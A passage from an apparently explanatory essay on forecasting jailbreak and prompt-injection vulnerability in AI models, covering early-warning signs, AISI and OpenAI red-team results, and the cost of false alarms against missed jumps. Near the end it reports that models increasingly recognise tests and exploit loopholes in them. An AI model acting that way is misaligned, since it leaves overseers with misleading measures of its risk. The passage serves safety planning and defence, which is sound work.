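In a harder test, the warning sign gave false alarms in all ten control runs. Howe had designed a language in which looking back at the previous token is useful in its own right, so the component that does this forms even if the skill never does. Requiring a second sign, an early improvement in the model's behaviour, removed every false alarm, but zero in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

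These forecasts cover small models and a skill with a precursor that researchers already knew. They also predict when an ability will appear during one training run, rather than the model size at which it will appear. A developer could use such a sign to schedule attack tests during training instead of waiting for the finished model. But in Howe's experiments on other small networks, the monitors best tuned to avoid false alarms failed worst when the training recipe changed.

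A developer who expects thresholds also needs a wider margin, because early warnings can fail. Making the old attacks less successful doesn't necessarily widen it. In the invented forecast, the coded attack succeeds 5% of the time however well the assistant resists everything else. A separate filter that could read the code and stop 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would cut that rate to 0.5% and the chance of a breach to 39%, within the company's limit.

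### Fresh tests after every training change

If training matters more than size, a forecast depends on the developer training the next model in the same way. The safest policy is to repeat the attack tests whenever the training changes, even if the model's size doesn't. At success rates as low as those in the invented forecast, each comparison takes thousands of attempts on each model.

The best-known trend in this area is the rise in the time that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak, which is one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. They needed ten minutes for one system and over seven hours for another released six months later. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

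Two systems are too few to establish a trend. AISI doesn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether they came from the same developer. The experts used an already public weakness in the first test but had to invent an attack in the second, which explains part of the difference. Both tests covered only biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. AISI writes that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and kinds of misuse people measure, and it warns against treating its report as a forecast.

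For example, if the 40-fold rise between the two results had repeated over the next six months, an attack would have taken about 280 hours of expert work, and a further repeat would have raised that to more than 11,000. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) reported that the institute's team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team was seeking hacking tips, so this result doesn't continue the same series, but it gives no sign of a 40-fold rise every six months.

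By the end of 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In February 2026, it announced an automated method for generating them against the best-defended systems. Such a method can reduce the effort needed to attack a model even when the model hasn't changed. AISI said in the press release that the trends report would become a regular publication, but it had not listed a second edition by late November 2026, so there is no official third measurement of expert time.

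OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, while GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. If every request the models didn't refuse counts as a success for the attacker, the success rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by 2.0 in log-odds. For prompt injections hidden in outside text, the success rate per attempt in OpenAI's automated tests fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The security company Gray Swan found a smaller improvement using its own collection of 1,810 attacks, estimating that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

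The improvement may look larger than it is. OpenAI explains that its fixed jailbreak tests contain prompts that attacker models designed to beat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. To check that the new model hadn't just learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It also ran longer attacks that adapted to the model's replies, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted all of a given number of attempts. A safety margin needs results in this form because they show the owner the risk at the number of attempts they expect.

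OpenAI credits new training techniques for the fall in the attack success rate from 41% to 8.5% between two models. This change is as abrupt as any of the apparent jumps in vulnerability, and if the rate had risen by the same amount, many people would have said that a weakness had suddenly emerged. A graph of earlier models' sizes could not have predicted the change in either direction.

Unexpected improvements should therefore make forecasters less confident, since they show how far a single release can depart from a trend. A release can also be worse than the trend predicts. In the red-team study, the attack success rate roughly tripled between Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, a rise of about 1.2 in log-odds. In the invented forecast, the same rise would eliminate the third assistant's entire margin and nearly all of the second's.

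A lower jailbreak success rate doesn't guarantee a wider safety margin, because the number of tolerable breaches can also fall. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated critical for cyber capability. In one outside test of finding and exploiting real software flaws, it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaks now succeed about a fifth as often on OpenAI's cyber tests, but if each success does five times as much damage, the expected harm is unchanged.

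### False alarms and missed jumps

Forecasts will sometimes be wrong, so a developer has to decide which mistake to risk. Acting on a false alarm wastes time and money, while missing a jump in vulnerability allows breaches. If acting costs A and would prevent a loss of M if a jump occurred, it saves money on average when the probability of a jump is greater than A/M. For example, if extra testing and defences cost $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss, they are worth the cost when that probability is above 2%.

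The balance also depends on how accurate the warnings are. Suppose 5 in every 100 releases bring a sudden new vulnerability, and an early-warning test catches 90% of these but also gives false alarms for 10% of the other releases. Only a third of the roughly 14 alarms will be real. The table shows the total cost over 100 releases, assuming that acting always prevents the loss.

| Policy | If a missed jump costs $50 million | If a missed jump costs $3 million |
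|---|---|---|
| Never act | $250 million | $15 million |
| Act on every alarm | $39 million | $15.5 million |
| Act on every release | $100 million | $100 million |

The test is worth having if missing a jump would cause a very large loss, even though most of its alarms are false, but it has no benefit if the loss would be small. The 5% rate is the hardest number to justify, because nobody has reliably counted how often vulnerabilities appear suddenly in new models.

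Developers have already acted on uncertain warnings. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release after an early assessment that the model might reach the critical level in cybersecurity, and later tests confirmed that it had. Although the warning was correct, OpenAI expected the model's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at launch, including the work of people defending computer systems.

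The *International AI Safety Report* says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. It also reports that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. The measured success rate, on which the margin depends, may therefore be too low.

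The harm from a missed jump depends partly on whether the developer can still fix the problem. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model within hours of discovering a new attack, so it can accept a narrower margin if it watches closely for breaches. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and AISI notes that the developer can no longer patch the model's weaknesses. An open model's margin therefore has to allow for every attack people will invent while it is in use.
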